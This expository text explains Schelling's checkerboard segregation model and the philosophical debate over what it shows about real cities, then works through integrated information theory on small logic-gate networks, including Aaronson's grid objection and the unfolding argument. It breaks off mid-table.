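Four agents are dissatisfied at the start, in squares B1, A2, B2 and B3. The O in B1 has four neighbours and only one is an O, so it moves down to C1, where two of its three neighbours are Os. Its departure satisfies the X in A2, which had two Xs among five neighbours and now has two among four. The X in B2 still has only three Xs among seven neighbours, so it moves left into the square the O left.

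That second move satisfies the O in B3, but it leaves the X in C3 with two Xs among five neighbours, down from three among six. This X is no longer content, so it moves to the corner, D4, after which everyone is content.

Across the whole board, the share of like neighbours rose from 26 out of 54 (48%) to 26 out of 40 (65%), although no agent required more than half of its neighbours to be like itself. Two agents that were dissatisfied at the start never moved, and one that was content at the start had to move.

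### How segregated the board becomes

Schelling ran his model by hand on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. The table gives his results for equal or nearly equal numbers of each colour.

| What each agent wants | Neighbours of the same colour at the end |
|---|---|
| About one-third of its neighbours like itself | Under 60% |
| At least half, with moves starting from the centre | 80% for one colour, 83% for the other |
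| At least half, with moves starting from a corner | About 90%, counting the agent itself |
| Three like neighbours in the eight squares, with no objection to the other colour | Just over 75% |

Both runs at one-half began from the same random board, on which 43 of the 138 agents were dissatisfied and about 10% had no neighbours of the other colour. By the end, the share with no neighbours of the other colour was 40% in one run and about two-thirds in the other. The order of moves therefore affected how far the colours separated, though the separation was striking in both runs.

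Schelling gave three reasons why segregation rose quickly as the threshold went from about 35% to 50%. A higher threshold makes more agents dissatisfied at the outset. It also leads each agent who moves to settle among more neighbours of its own colour, each of whom gains a neighbour of the same colour. Finally, each move is more likely to make contented agents dissatisfied.

In later accounts, the agents often want only 30% of their neighbors to be like them, whereas Schelling called the segregation at about one-third "slight". He based this on only a few small boards. Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, simulated 54 versions of the rules on a board of about 10,000 squares. With Schelling's own rules, segregation began at a threshold of about 0.3. When agents counted everyone within ten squares as neighbors, it began at about 0.45 if they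 searched for the nearest suitable square and about 0.35 if they searched at random.

Chance explains much of the difference. On a random board, the share of like neighbours among eight agents has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so many agents start below 30% and set off a chain of moves. On a half-full board, a neighbourhood with a radius of ten squares contains about 157 agents, and the standard deviation falls to 4 points, so very few agents start far from an even mix.

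The same statistics can prevent segregation at high thresholds. Suppose agents with these larger neighbourhoods demand that 70% of their neighbours share their colour, and will move only to a square that meets this demand. That is five standard deviations above the average, so the board probably has no such square. Nearly everyone is dissatisfied, nobody can move, and the colours stay mixed. Boke and colleagues found that this no longer happened when agents could move to any square that improved their share, so the cause was the original all-or-nothing rule for satisfaction.

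Of the 54 versions, 14 had a single transition from mixing to segregation as the threshold rose. Another 20 went back to mixing at high thresholds, 10 never segregated, and in the remaining 10 the outcome depended on how far agents searched. A change in how agents search or choose a square can decide whether segregation appears in Schelling's model, whereas the Ising model's critical exponents stay the same under many changes of detail.

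American Scientist's *The Math of Segregation* describes a proof for one simple version of the model, in which everyone wants half of their neighbours to share their colour and unhappy agents of opposite colours swap places. The proof shows that the agents end up in blocks whose size depends on the radius of a neighbourhood and not on the size of the population, so a larger population has more blocks but not bigger ones.

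### What the model leaves out

Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination, legal or illegal, and the sorting of people by income, both of which also cause segregation. He wrote that his own subject might rank only third in importance, because organised segregation raises questions of civil rights and economic segregation raises questions of equity. He also doubted that the three could be neatly separated, since someone who chooses a district for its schools is also choosing neighbours who care about schools.

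Other assumptions distort how people move. Agents know the colour of everyone nearby, every vacant square is open to both colours, and moving costs nothing. In a version played along a line, Schelling limited how far members of a small minority could travel, and let those who could not reach a satisfactory place settle for a slightly worse one. They formed more, smaller clusters, and all of them still ended up with the neighbours they wanted. A cost of moving could therefore change the pattern of segregation without preventing it.

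The random start is also unrealistic, since, as Reutlinger and colleagues note, the inhabitants of Chicago and Detroit were never randomly distributed. The starting arrangement matters because complete segregation is stable under the model's rules. No agent wants to be the first to move into an area where everyone is of the other colour. If a government repealed a law that had divided a city, agents who followed Schelling's rules would keep the city divided, and its map would look much like that of a city divided by its residents' own moves.

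Schelling was careful about which results to carry over to real cities. On one board, the minority ended up in territory that was 83% full, while the majority's territory was 64% full. He called this difference suggestive but hard to relate to real housing, because the model has no incomes, family sizes or prices for space.

### Looking for the process in real cities

A city's segregation is poor evidence that it came about in the way Schelling described. Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2012), in *Segregation That No One Seeks*, built versions of his model in which agents prefer to be in the minority. The agents still tended to separate as long as they cared about the make-up of the wider community, so nobody can infer the residents' preferences from the pattern.

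Better evidence would come from studies that follow households over time. These would have to show that people hold the kind of preferences the model assumes, that they leave when the mix around them changes, even after allowing for rents, incomes and schools, and that their moves prompt others to leave. To attribute the segregation to mild preferences, researchers would also need reason to think that there would have been less segregation without those preferences.

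Davis, Easton and Thies (2024) tested one part of this. They built a model of how people choose neighbourhoods in which the racial make-up of adjacent areas can affect an area's appeal. Schelling's checkerboard and his model of a single neighbourhood with fixed boundaries are both special cases of it. They compared predictions from simulations with US census data from 1970 to 2000. The data supported an influence from adjacent areas, and this influence helped explain where neighbourhoods tipped (changed drastically in racial make-up).

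This is evidence that local racial preferences, like those in the checkerboard model, were affecting American cities in those decades. But many of the cities were already heavily segregated in 1970, so the study does not show that these preferences originally divided them. The influence of adjacent areas also does not show that the preferences were mild.

Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, cites surveys in which people tended to want a small or large majority of their own group around them, and other work that blames housing discrimination for segregation. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America.

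A further difficulty is that segregation has declined since the 1970s, as Dubois and Muller (2016) point out in *Segregation and the Perception of the Minority*, whereas Schelling's model predicts high levels even among people who prefer integration. The decline may be due to changes in preferences or housing laws, as a defender of the model could argue, but nothing in the model would explain those changes.

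### Credible worlds and impossible ones

Schelling himself allowed simple models an ambitious purpose, as first approximations to build on, and a more modest one. The blog post *schelling on the purposes of modelling* (2008) reproduces the passage in which he distinguishes them. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether the checkerboard can teach anything about real cities without additions to the model.

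The economist Robert Sugden argued in 2000 that a model of this kind is a "credible world", an imaginary place that could be real given what we know about how people behave. Someone who has studied several cities might draw a conclusion about another one, and Sugden thinks we can reason in the same way from imaginary cities to real ones. He therefore thinks the checkerboard may explain how segregation actually happens.

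An inference from Schelling's checkerboard to a real city is weaker than one between real cities, which resemble each other partly because they share laws, banks and histories that the checkerboard lacks. A reader who knows how American lenders and estate agents treated black families may not find a model without lenders or estate agents a credible guide to Chicago.

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff requires less of a model. In his 2009 account, we learn from a model if it gives us good reason to change our confidence in some hypothesis about the world, and a model can do this without resembling the world. The checkerboard produces segregation without strong discriminatory preferences, so the many people who believed that widespread segregation was impossible without such preferences should be less sure, even if they learn nothing about what happened in any real city.

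A counterexample on Schelling's checkerboard refutes a claim about real cities only if a real city could work like the checkerboard. In *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, Fumagalli objects to inferring such possibilities from minimal models. He uses the term in Grüne-Yanoff's strict sense, for models that resemble nothing in the world, obey no natural laws and isolate no real causes. Defenders of these models distinguish epistemic possibility (what our knowledge does not rule out) from objective possibility (what a thing really could do), and hold that a minimal model can justify claims about the objective possibilities of real targets. Fumagalli denies that it can do so by itself, and he had argued earlier that modellers also need true information about the target.

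The checkerboard is probably not minimal in this strict sense, since real people live in particular places, notice their neighbours and sometimes move because of them. The philosopher Emrah Aydinonat holds that we already know people tend to avoid being in an extreme minority. If so, the extra information that Fumagalli demands is available, and the checkerboard shows what could happen when many people act on this tendency at once, which is hard to foresee without the model. That conclusion depends on the facts about people as well as on the model, so Fumagalli can accept it.

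### Accurate, but of what?

Nguyen thinks the trouble comes from reading toy models too literally. In Schelling's model, agents with low thresholds almost always end up segregated. Nguyen would conclude that a city whose residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' skin colour is susceptible to segregation, not that it will almost certainly become segregated. This claim is vaguer, but it can be true of Chicago even if something else prevents segregation there, just as smoking makes a person susceptible to lung cancer even if they never develop it. He also finds it plausible that the model explains how cities actually behave.

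Reutlinger and colleagues reject that last step, much as they do for the model in which agents pool and split their money. Nobody has shown that income makes no difference to segregation. There is also no law for how preferences combine with income and discrimination, as there is in mechanics for how gravity and air resistance combine. They conclude that the checkerboard explains only how segregation could come about.

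Verreault-Julien accepts part of each view. He writes a how-actually explanation as "p because q" and a how-possibly explanation as "possibly (p because q)". In most how-possibly explanations q is itself only a possibility, as when someone suggests that competition with modern humans may have wiped out the Neanderthals. In Schelling's case, he argues, p and q are both true. Cities are segregated, and mild preferences have the power to segregate them, but it is only possible that the first is true because of the second.

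He compares this to a mug that is fragile but well wrapped. If someone smashes it with enormous force, its fragility does not explain why it broke. He applies the same test to segregation by asking whether it would still exist if people had no mild preferences for neighbours like themselves. The surveys and the evidence of discrimination suggest to him that it would, so mild preferences do not explain it.

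Genuine causes can fail this test. If preferences and discrimination were each enough to segregate a city, removing either would leave the city segregated, so both would fail. Verreault-Julien acknowledges that segregation may have several sufficient causes, but replies that in that case nobody can say that preferences explain it. He quotes the sociologist Mark Fossett, who wrote in 2006 that the data needed to estimate the separate effects of discrimination and preferences in real cities "simply do not exist".

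The surveys count more directly against mild preferences as the explanation, but they are compatible with much of Schelling's process. People who insist on a majority of their own group can also leave a neighbourhood when its mix changes, which can make those who remain dissatisfied in turn. A city of such people could segregate through the same chain of moves, but it would not be an example of the result that made the model famous, that even mild preferences can produce strong segregation.

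## Networks of a few logic gates in integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives researchers a way to interpret its toy networks, whereas Schelling's checkerboard has no such wider theory. A typical network has three to six units, each either on or off, and the simplest has two. On such a network, a reader can follow step by step how φ and Φ are calculated from IIT's definitions.

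### Two units that copy each other

Two networks each have two units, A and B, which are either on (1) or off (0) and update at the same moment. In the first network each unit copies the other, and in the second each unit copies itself.

| A and B now | Next, if they copy each other | Next, if they copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| 0 1 | 1 0 | 0 1 |
| 1 0 | 0 1 | 1 0 |
| 1 1 | 1 1 | 1 1 |

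A researcher fills in this table by setting the network to each state in turn and recording what follows. If the units are noisy, the table holds a probability for every pair of states. IIT needs the whole table, including states that the network never reaches by itself. For example, if both units start on, they stay on forever whether they copy each other or themselves. The two networks behave differently only if someone switches A off. B then goes off at the next step if the units copy each other, and stays on if they copy themselves.

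Suppose both units are on. The next state is certain to be 1 1 in either network, but from a random starting state it would be 1 1 only a quarter of the time. Intrinsic information measures this difference:

ii = p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the probability of a particular next state given the present one, and q is the probability of that next state averaged over all possible present states. The researcher calculates this value for every possible next state and keeps the highest, which is 1 × log₂(1/0.25), or 2 intrinsic bits (ibits), in both networks. A similar calculation finds the earlier state that best accounts for the present one, and it also gives 2 ibits in both networks.

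So far the networks score the same. IIT separates them by asking how much of this information survives when the researcher cuts the system into parts. To cut a connection, she replaces its signal with a coin toss. The loss is

φ = p × log₂(p / p_cut)

where p_cut is the probability of the same next state after the cut. If the units copy each other, cutting the connection from B to A leaves A's next state to chance, so p_cut is 1/2 and the loss is 1 ibit. Cutting both connections reduces p_cut to 1/4 and costs 2 ibits. If the units copy themselves, no connection runs between them, so separating them costs nothing and φ is zero for the pair.

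IIT uses the least damaging cut because a system is only as unified as its weakest point. Cuts through more connections tend to do more damage, so the researcher divides each loss by the number of connections the cut could affect and chooses the cut with the smallest ratio. For the units that copy each other, every cut has a ratio of 1, so she breaks the tie by choosing the cut with the largest loss before division, which gives a φ of 2 ibits. She then repeats the test for the past and uses the lower of the two values.

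A cut can block signals in one direction only, so a unit that influences the others but receives nothing back does not count as part of the system. A network without loops therefore has a φ of zero.

The researcher next compares every overlapping set of units and keeps the one with the highest φ, which IIT's developers call a complex. When the units copy each other, the pair is the complex, because A's next state depends only on B and so A alone has no power over itself. When each unit copies itself, each is a separate complex.

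The last step is to work out the complex's cause–effect structure. A subset of units contributes a distinction if it has causes and effects within the complex that its parts do not have separately. In the pair, A specifies that B was on and will be on, and B specifies the same about A. Each distinction has a φ of 1 ibit. A and B together specify nothing further, so they do not contribute a third. There is also a relation wherever causes or effects concern the same unit in the same state. The cause and effect of A's distinction both concern B being on, which adds a relation worth 1 ibit, and B's distinction likewise adds another. The total, Φ, is 4 ibits.

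### Published examples

The networks in the paper on IIT 4.0 by Albantakis and colleagues have noisy units. A unit switches on with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−k × input))

where the input is a weighted sum of the states of the units connected to it, with on counting as +1 and off as −1. A larger k means less noise. With k = 4, a unit that copies a single neighbour does so correctly about 98% of the time.

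In one example with three units, a is off and B and C are on. The published φ is 0.04 for a alone, 0.17 for a and B together, and 0.13 for all three. The pair a and B has the highest φ, so it is the complex, and C is part of its background. The three units together are also integrated to some degree, but IIT denies that this whole has an experience, because it overlaps with the more integrated pair.

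The same paper compares five networks of six units, all with k = 4 and only unit A on. They differ in their wiring.

| Wiring | Complexes | Printed results |
|---|---|---|
| Signals pass through a bottleneck at A | A with b; c, d, e and f singly | Low Φ |
| Three strongly linked pairs, weakly linked to each other | The three pairs | Low Φ, with two or three distinctions in each pair |
| A one-way ring in which each unit copies the one before | All six units | φ = 1.74, Φ = 7.65 |
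| A lattice of specialised units with overlapping inputs and outputs | All six units | Φ = 11,452, with 27 distinctions and over 1.5 million relations |
| A slightly altered lattice | A, b, e and f; c with d | φ = 0.27 for the four units, 0.15 for all six |

The ring is simple enough to check by hand. Each unit's distinction contributes 0.982 × log₂(0.982/0.5), or about 0.956 ibits, so the six total 5.74. Two units on either side of a third are related through it, since it is an effect of one and a cause of the other. In two of the six such pairs, the units specify different states for the one between them, because A is on and the rest are off. The other four relations contribute about 0.478 ibits each, which brings the total to 7.65.

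The lattice has the same number of units as the ring, but its Φ is about 1,500 times as large. The size of this gap would be hard to guess without calculating it, though a lattice is likely to score higher under the definition of Φ because overlapping connections create more distinctions and each distinction can enter into many relations.

### Why exact calculation stops at small networks

| Units | States | Entries in the transition table | Sets of units to compare | Ways to divide the whole network into groups | Most relations possible |
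|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 7 | 4 | 127 |
| 6 | 64 | 4,096 | 63 | 202 | 9.2 × 10^18 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 million | 1,023 | 115,974 | about 10^308 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion | about 1 million | about 52 trillion | about 10^315,652 |

These figures underestimate the work because each division into groups allows several directions of cut, and the researcher must repeat the search for every set of units. Albantakis and colleagues found a formula for the number of relations and their total φ, so researchers don't have to list the relations one by one. The other steps still limit a complete analysis to a few units.

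Extending the analysis to brains would require more than faster computers. Barrett and colleagues point out that the toy units have no parts, and that their next state depends only on their present one. A neuron has parts within parts, down to individual particles, and IIT requires researchers to compare every way of grouping them into units. Under many of those groupings, the next state also depends on earlier states, and IIT's formulas then have no definite answer. The formulas also start by treating all states as equally likely, which makes no sense for a continuous quantity without fixed limits, such as voltage.

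Studies of people therefore use substitutes for Φ. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. It is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking rest, and doctors use it to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues call it a proxy and not an approximation, because Φ is undefined for brains and so nobody can say how far the index is from it. When researchers tested several proposed substitutes on simple simulated systems, the measures often moved in opposite directions.

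### What the small networks contributed

IIT has changed repeatedly since 2004. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) set out version 3.0, and version 4.0 followed in 2022. Albantakis credits toy networks with several of the advances, including the current measure of intrinsic information.

Intrinsic information (ii) falls when units that contribute only noise are added, which discourages a complex from growing to include them. A unit that reliably copies itself has 1 ibit of intrinsic information. If it is joined by a unit that tosses a coin at every step, the best prediction of the pair's next state has a probability of only 1/2, against 1/4 by chance, so ii falls to 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.5 ibits. A second coin-tosser reduces it to 0.25. Mutual information, a standard measure, would stay at 1 bit throughout. The example cannot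 show whether consciousness works like this.

Small networks also showed why the calculation has to adjust for the size of a cut. If a narrow bridge joins two large groups of units, the natural weak point is the bridge. Without the adjustment, the least damaging cut might instead separate a single unit at the edge from the rest of the network.

The network of three weakly linked pairs illustrates how IIT explains why the cerebellum does not seem to contribute to a person's consciousness, even though it has several times more neurons than the cerebral cortex. Albantakis and colleagues attribute this to the cerebellum's highly modular wiring, which would make it split into many small complexes, as the six units do. Neurologists already knew this about the cerebellum, so explaining it is weaker evidence for IIT than a successful prediction would be. The explanation also assumes that billions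 of real neurons split along weak connections in the same way as six idealised units.

The prediction about silent neurons is more distinctive. Albantakis and colleagues analyse a network of five units in which A, B and E are on. It has 23 distinctions and a Φ of 22.26 ibits. Switching E off leaves the number of distinctions unchanged and lowers Φ only somewhat, since E can still come on. They then lock E off so that nothing can switch it on. The complex shrinks to four units with 14 distinctions, and Φ drops to 3.35 ibits. E is off in both cases, so recordings of the network at that moment would be identical.

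The same reasoning implies that disabling neurons that were already silent should change a person's experience. This would not follow from a theory that ties experience to neural activity alone. In August 2025, Albantakis described the prediction as under evaluation, citing an experiment by Olcese and colleagues.

### Felt space and felt time

Researchers have also used toy networks to explain why particular experiences feel as they do. In 2019 Andrew Haun and Giulio Tononi, the creator of IIT, proposed that space feels extended because of grids of neurons like those in the visual areas at the back of the brain.

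A simple example is a row of three units, a, b and c, in which each unit influences its immediate neighbours. Separating a from b, or b from c, means cutting a connection, so the pairs ab and bc each contribute to the cause–effect structure, as do the single units and the whole row. The pair ac contributes nothing of its own because a and c have no direct connection. The structure therefore reflects b's position between a and c.

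In a two-dimensional grid, every connected patch of units contributes in this way. Patches overlap, sit inside larger patches and join up, as regions of the visual field do. Haun and Tononi identify each patch with a region of experienced space. Barrett and colleagues, who criticise much of IIT, consider this a notable achievement and say that no other major theory of consciousness accounts for such widespread features of experience. The account also avoids the problem of calculating Φ, since the pattern of connections alone determines which patches contribute.

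In 2024 Comolatti and colleagues gave a similar account of how time feels. They used units connected in one direction only, so that each group's causes lie on one side of it and its effects on the other, and they identified this asymmetry with the feeling that time flows. A one-way chain on its own would have a φ of zero, because the units at the end have no influence on those at the start. Under IIT, such a chain could therefore contribute to experience only within a larger system that has loops.

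These models show that a grid's cause–effect structure can have the same form as experienced space. A skeptic of IIT can accept this but deny that the structure is the experience. A road map also preserves which places lie next to each other, yet nobody concludes that the map experiences space. IIT's supporters would answer that a map's regions do not act on one another, but that answer assumes that causal power determines whether a structure is an experience.

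### Aaronson's counterexample

If a grid of neurons can produce an experience of space, a grid of electronic gates might do so too. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used circuits of this general kind to argue against IIT in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He worked with a simplified form of the theory as it then stood, in which Φ was the information lost across the weakest cut, much like φ in version 4.0.

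To calculate it, researchers divide the system's variables into two groups, A and B. They randomise the inputs from A, hold those from B fixed, and measure how unpredictable B's outputs become. They then do the reverse and add the two results. As in IIT 4.0, an adjustment stops uneven divisions from always appearing weakest.

Aaronson's example is a system of n numbers that only multiplies them by a fixed table of numbers, a Vandermonde matrix. This is equivalent to evaluating a polynomial at n points, an operation used in the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs. Every output depends on every input. The formula he was using gave no answer because no division of the system into two groups was weaker than any other, so he repeated half the rows of the matrix to create a unique weakest division. Φ then came to half the information the system can hold. Aaronson pointed out that repeating rows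 gave the system a large, definite Φ even though it made the system less integrated in any ordinary sense. With about 10^14 numbers, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain.

A system in which every part directly affects every other would be hard to wire, but Aaronson argued that sparse circuits, such as those arranged as expander graphs, would do nearly as well. In an expander graph, each gate has only a few connections, yet any group of gates links to a larger group of others.

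He was willing to accept that a thermostat might be slightly conscious, but he objected that, according to IIT, a circuit that does nothing intelligent could be far more conscious than any human. Since nobody can measure consciousness directly, he thought the main test of a theory of consciousness was whether it agrees with common sense on clear cases.

### Tononi accepts the result

Tononi sent a 14-page reply, which Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, published and answered. Tononi accepted that a large network of simple gates could be conscious and said that even an expander was unnecessary. A flat square grid of XOR gates would do. (A two-input XOR gate switches on when exactly one of its inputs is on.)

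On Aaronson's measure, the grid's Φ grows with the square root of the number of gates. A grid of a million gates is 1,000 gates wide, so a cut down the middle severs about 1,000 links. Cutting one link splits a single line of gates in two, so its Φ stays tiny however long the line is. Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, notes that the grid keeps its high Φ even when all its gates are at 0 and nothing ever changes.

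Tononi argued that such a grid would have an experience like that of looking at a blank wall. Although that experience seems empty, a viewer is immediately aware of countless locations, some near each other and some far apart, some to the left or right of others. Tononi held that something physical must account for these relations, and that a grid can do so whether its elements are on or off.

Aaronson replied that seeing a wall feels like something, but this does not mean that being a wall does. This partly misses the point, since Tononi's claim was about a grid that creates the experience, not about the wall. Aaronson's stronger reply is that a stretched rope also looks structured, with points to the left, to the right and in between, yet under IIT a grid of gates has experience and a line of gates does not. In IIT, the difference arises because a line is easy to cut, but that reason comes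 from the theory's measure of integration, not from what it is like to look at ropes and walls.

Barrett and colleagues try to make the result easier to accept. They argue that an inactive grid would have an unchanging experience of only empty space, without even a sense of time. They recommend describing consciousness with several measures, such as average Φ, how much the contents of experience vary and how complex they are. The grid would score highly only on average Φ.

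This makes the grid's supposed experience seem less impressive, but it changes the theory, because Albantakis and colleagues define Φ as the quantity of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that an unchanging grid would have one experience when someone first assembled it and none afterwards. That is difficult to reconcile with IIT's formulas, which give the same result for the same state at every step.

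### Whether the grid refutes the theory

Aaronson's argument relies on the premises that IIT implies the grid is conscious and that the grid is not conscious. Mathematics supports the first premise, and Tononi agrees with it, but the second is a matter of judgement. With the Kac ring, everyone could watch the balls return to their original colours, so nobody could defend Boltzmann's argument by denying the outcome, but no comparable observation is available for the grid.

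Tononi compared relying on common sense to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Aaronson answered that some cases help to fix what a word means. If a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, physicists would reject the thermometer, since they partly define heat as something boiling water has more of than ice. He thinks the difference between people and DVD players helps to fix the meaning of "consciousness" in the same way. A defender could reply that people know their own consciousness directly but only infer its absence in a machine, so the DVD player is a less certain example than ice.

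Aaronson also accused Tononi of applying a double standard. Tononi had cited the cerebellum as evidence for IIT, since removing it hardly affects consciousness. Aaronson replied that the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness whose loss no patient would notice. He argued that if common sense can rule this out, it can also rule out a conscious grid.

The patients' reports do support the narrower claim that the cerebellum is not part of the system whose experiences they describe. Within IIT, this can serve as evidence about where the brain's main complex lies. The reports don't support what IIT implies about the experience of the cerebellum itself or of a grid, because neither can report anything.

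Tononi kept IIT consistent by accepting that the grid is conscious, but this did not make the theory more likely to be true. Readers who are more confident that the grid has no experience than they are of IIT's starting assumptions should still reject the theory. Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, agrees that the implications are weird, and gives the example of a simple grid with ten times a brain's Φ, which under IIT would be ten times as conscious. Albantakis may be right to oppose adding arbitrary conditions to rule out simple systems, but that doesn't answer the objection that IIT implies a simple system could be more conscious than a person.

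### The dispute over testability

In September 2023, more than 100 academics signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. The letter followed publicity about the Cogitate consortium's comparison of IIT with global workspace theory. According to the passages in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, the signatories objected that experiments had tested only auxiliary claims, which many other theories share. They accepted that IIT might have intellectual merit.

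*Nature Neuroscience* published an exchange on the charge in March 2025. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025) argued that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. IIT-Concerned is the critics' collective name. The unfolding argument, which involves systems that behave alike but have different wiring, raises a similar worry. Zimmer (2025), in *The New York Times*, quotes the reply by Tononi and colleagues that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact". Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, assessed the charge as third parties and looked for lessons for the field.

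IIT's developers have made several predictions about people. Besides the one about silent neurons, they expect that changing the strength of connections in the main complex will alter experience even if neural activity stays the same. They also expect that someone who completely loses part of the main complex will not notice that anything is missing.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish a weak form of IIT from a strong one. In the weak form, researchers look for measures of integration and information that track consciousness in particular experiments. The strong form holds that every experience, in any physical system, is identical to a cause–effect structure. The magnetic-pulse results support weak IIT but also fit other theories, including global workspace theory. So the critics are right that the best-known evidence does not test IIT's central claim.

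The silent-neuron prediction comes closer, because it depends on IIT's claim that experience consists in causal power rather than activity. If researchers disabled silent neurons in someone's visual cortex and the person's experience did not change, that would count against IIT, though its supporters could reply that those neurons lay outside the main complex. Nobody could check that reply by calculation, because φ has no definite value for a brain, so the test would be fair only if both sides agreed beforehand which neurons belong to the complex.

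## Pairs of systems that behave alike but are wired differently

Much of the dispute over whether IIT is testable concerns pairs of systems that do the same job with different wiring. Both systems in one very small pair compute parity, meaning they determine whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

The first system is a single unit with a loop back to itself. It starts at 0, and at each step it combines its own state with the next input:

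new state = old state XOR input

The unit therefore keeps its state when the input is 0 and switches when the input is 1. The second system is a chain of three units without loops. The first unit takes the first input. The second combines the first unit's state with the second input by the same rule, and the third combines the second unit's state with the third input. The table shows both systems processing the inputs 1, 0 and 1.

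| Step | Input | Looped unit | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | First unit: 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Second unit: 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Third unit: 0 |

Both end at 0, because the sequence has an even number of 1s, and they agree on the other seven possible sequences too. The chain needs a new unit for every input, so a hundred inputs take a hundred units, whereas the looped unit can handle a sequence of any length.

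IIT assigns the two systems different values of φ. For any given input, the looped unit's present state determines its next one, so its φ is 1 ibit. Influence in the chain runs only one way, so its φ is zero. The theory therefore implies that the single unit has a small amount of experience and the chain has none, even though their outputs are the same.

### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) used pairs like this in *The Unfolding Argument* to argue that IIT is either false or unscientific. They made the same argument against recurrent processing theory, Victor Lamme's view that consciousness arises when higher areas of the brain send signals back to lower ones. They called both "causal structure theories" because both make consciousness depend on how a system's parts influence one another.

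Mathematicians have proved that a large enough feed-forward network can imitate almost any input–output function as closely as anyone wants, and that recurrent networks can do so too. In practice, both kinds have reached superhuman scores in Atari video games. The argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in research on consciousness these depend on people's reports of what they experience.
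2. For any recurrent system there is a feed-forward system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that some internal feature indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out which features do.

Doerig and colleagues conclude that causal structure theories are either false or outside science. Supporters who accept that a feed-forward twin could be conscious concede that their theory is false, while those who deny it make a claim that no experiment could support.

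Suppose a surgeon replaces the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant. The implant receives and sends the same signals as the original tissue, so the rest of her brain works as before. She passes every hearing test and describes sounds as she always did. A supporter of IIT who claims that her experience of sound has changed cannot cite anything she says or does as evidence.

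Doerig and colleagues also show how to raise a feed-forward network's φ without changing its outputs. They insert one of Aaronson's high-φ devices, followed by extra layers that undo its effect. This can make φ arbitrarily high. If they insert a different recurrent network, the system could report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it experiences smelling ham.

They accept that feed-forward versions often need many more neurons and that probably nobody will ever see an unfolded cortex. The need for extra neurons helps them explain why measures related to φ distinguish waking from deep sleep. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on limited energy, so it reuses neurons through loops. High integration may therefore accompany efficient processing without being identical to consciousness. This explanation fits the results in people about as well as IIT does.

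A researcher who accepts the fourth premise can still learn from experiments on people that certain loops accompany reported experience. But it is unclear how to apply that finding to a twin that gives the same reports without the loops. In people the loops and the reports occur together, so evidence from people cannot show whether the loops matter or only the reports do.

### Substituting any system with the same reports

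Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem extends well beyond theories of causal structure. In their account, a test compares what the theory predicts about a person from internal data, such as a brain scan, with what the experimenter infers from what that person says or does. If the theory predicts that someone is seeing a dog and she reports a cat, the mismatch counts against the theory.

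The experimenter then substitutes a system that gives the same reports but works differently inside, such as a feed-forward network, a Turing machine or a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that follow a simple rule). The inference stays the same because it depends only on the reports, but the prediction changes. A theory that was right about the first system is therefore wrong about the second.

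Kleiner and Hoel conclude that if predictions and inferences are independent, every theory with even minimal content is already false. If a theory's predictions depend strictly on reports, the two can never disagree, so no experiment could count against the theory. They regard this as a problem with how the field tests theories and look for solutions.

Doerig and colleagues exempt global workspace theory from their argument because a feed-forward network can also broadcast information, with each layer copying the workspace's contents to the next and other processes reading them as they pass. Kleiner and Hoel include the neural version of the theory in theirs, which makes predictions from activity in long-range connections in the brain. Both can be right, since Doerig and colleagues treat the workspace as a function while Kleiner and Hoel treat it as a mechanism. Albantakis points out that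 someone who treats it purely as a function would need a way, which nobody has, to tell which behaviour shows that a lookup table contains a workspace.

The substitution argument also assumes that every system's reports are equally good evidence. An experimenter who hears a person say "I see a cat" relies partly on knowing that the speaker is human and awake. If she would not draw the same conclusion from a cellular automaton that gave the same report, her inference changes when one system is substituted for the other, and the mismatch need not arise. She would then have to justify treating the two systems differently without assuming the theory she is testing.

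### A feed-forward twin of the same size

In the parity example, the chain has more units than the looped system, so someone could argue that efficiency makes the difference. Hanson and Walker (2019) removed the difference in efficiency in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*. A philosophical zombie is a system that behaves as if it were conscious but has no experience.

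They treat each system as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for which state comes next. Their simplest example has two units, an AND gate that switches on if both units were on and an OR gate that switches on if at least one was. The table compares this system with one in which the first unit copies itself and the second is an OR gate that reads both.

| State | AND/OR units now | Next | COPY/OR units now | Next |
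|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| L | 1 1 | 1 1 | 0 1 | 0 1 |
| M | 0 1 | 0 1 | 1 1 | 1 1 |
| N | 1 0 | 0 1 | 1 0 | 1 1 |

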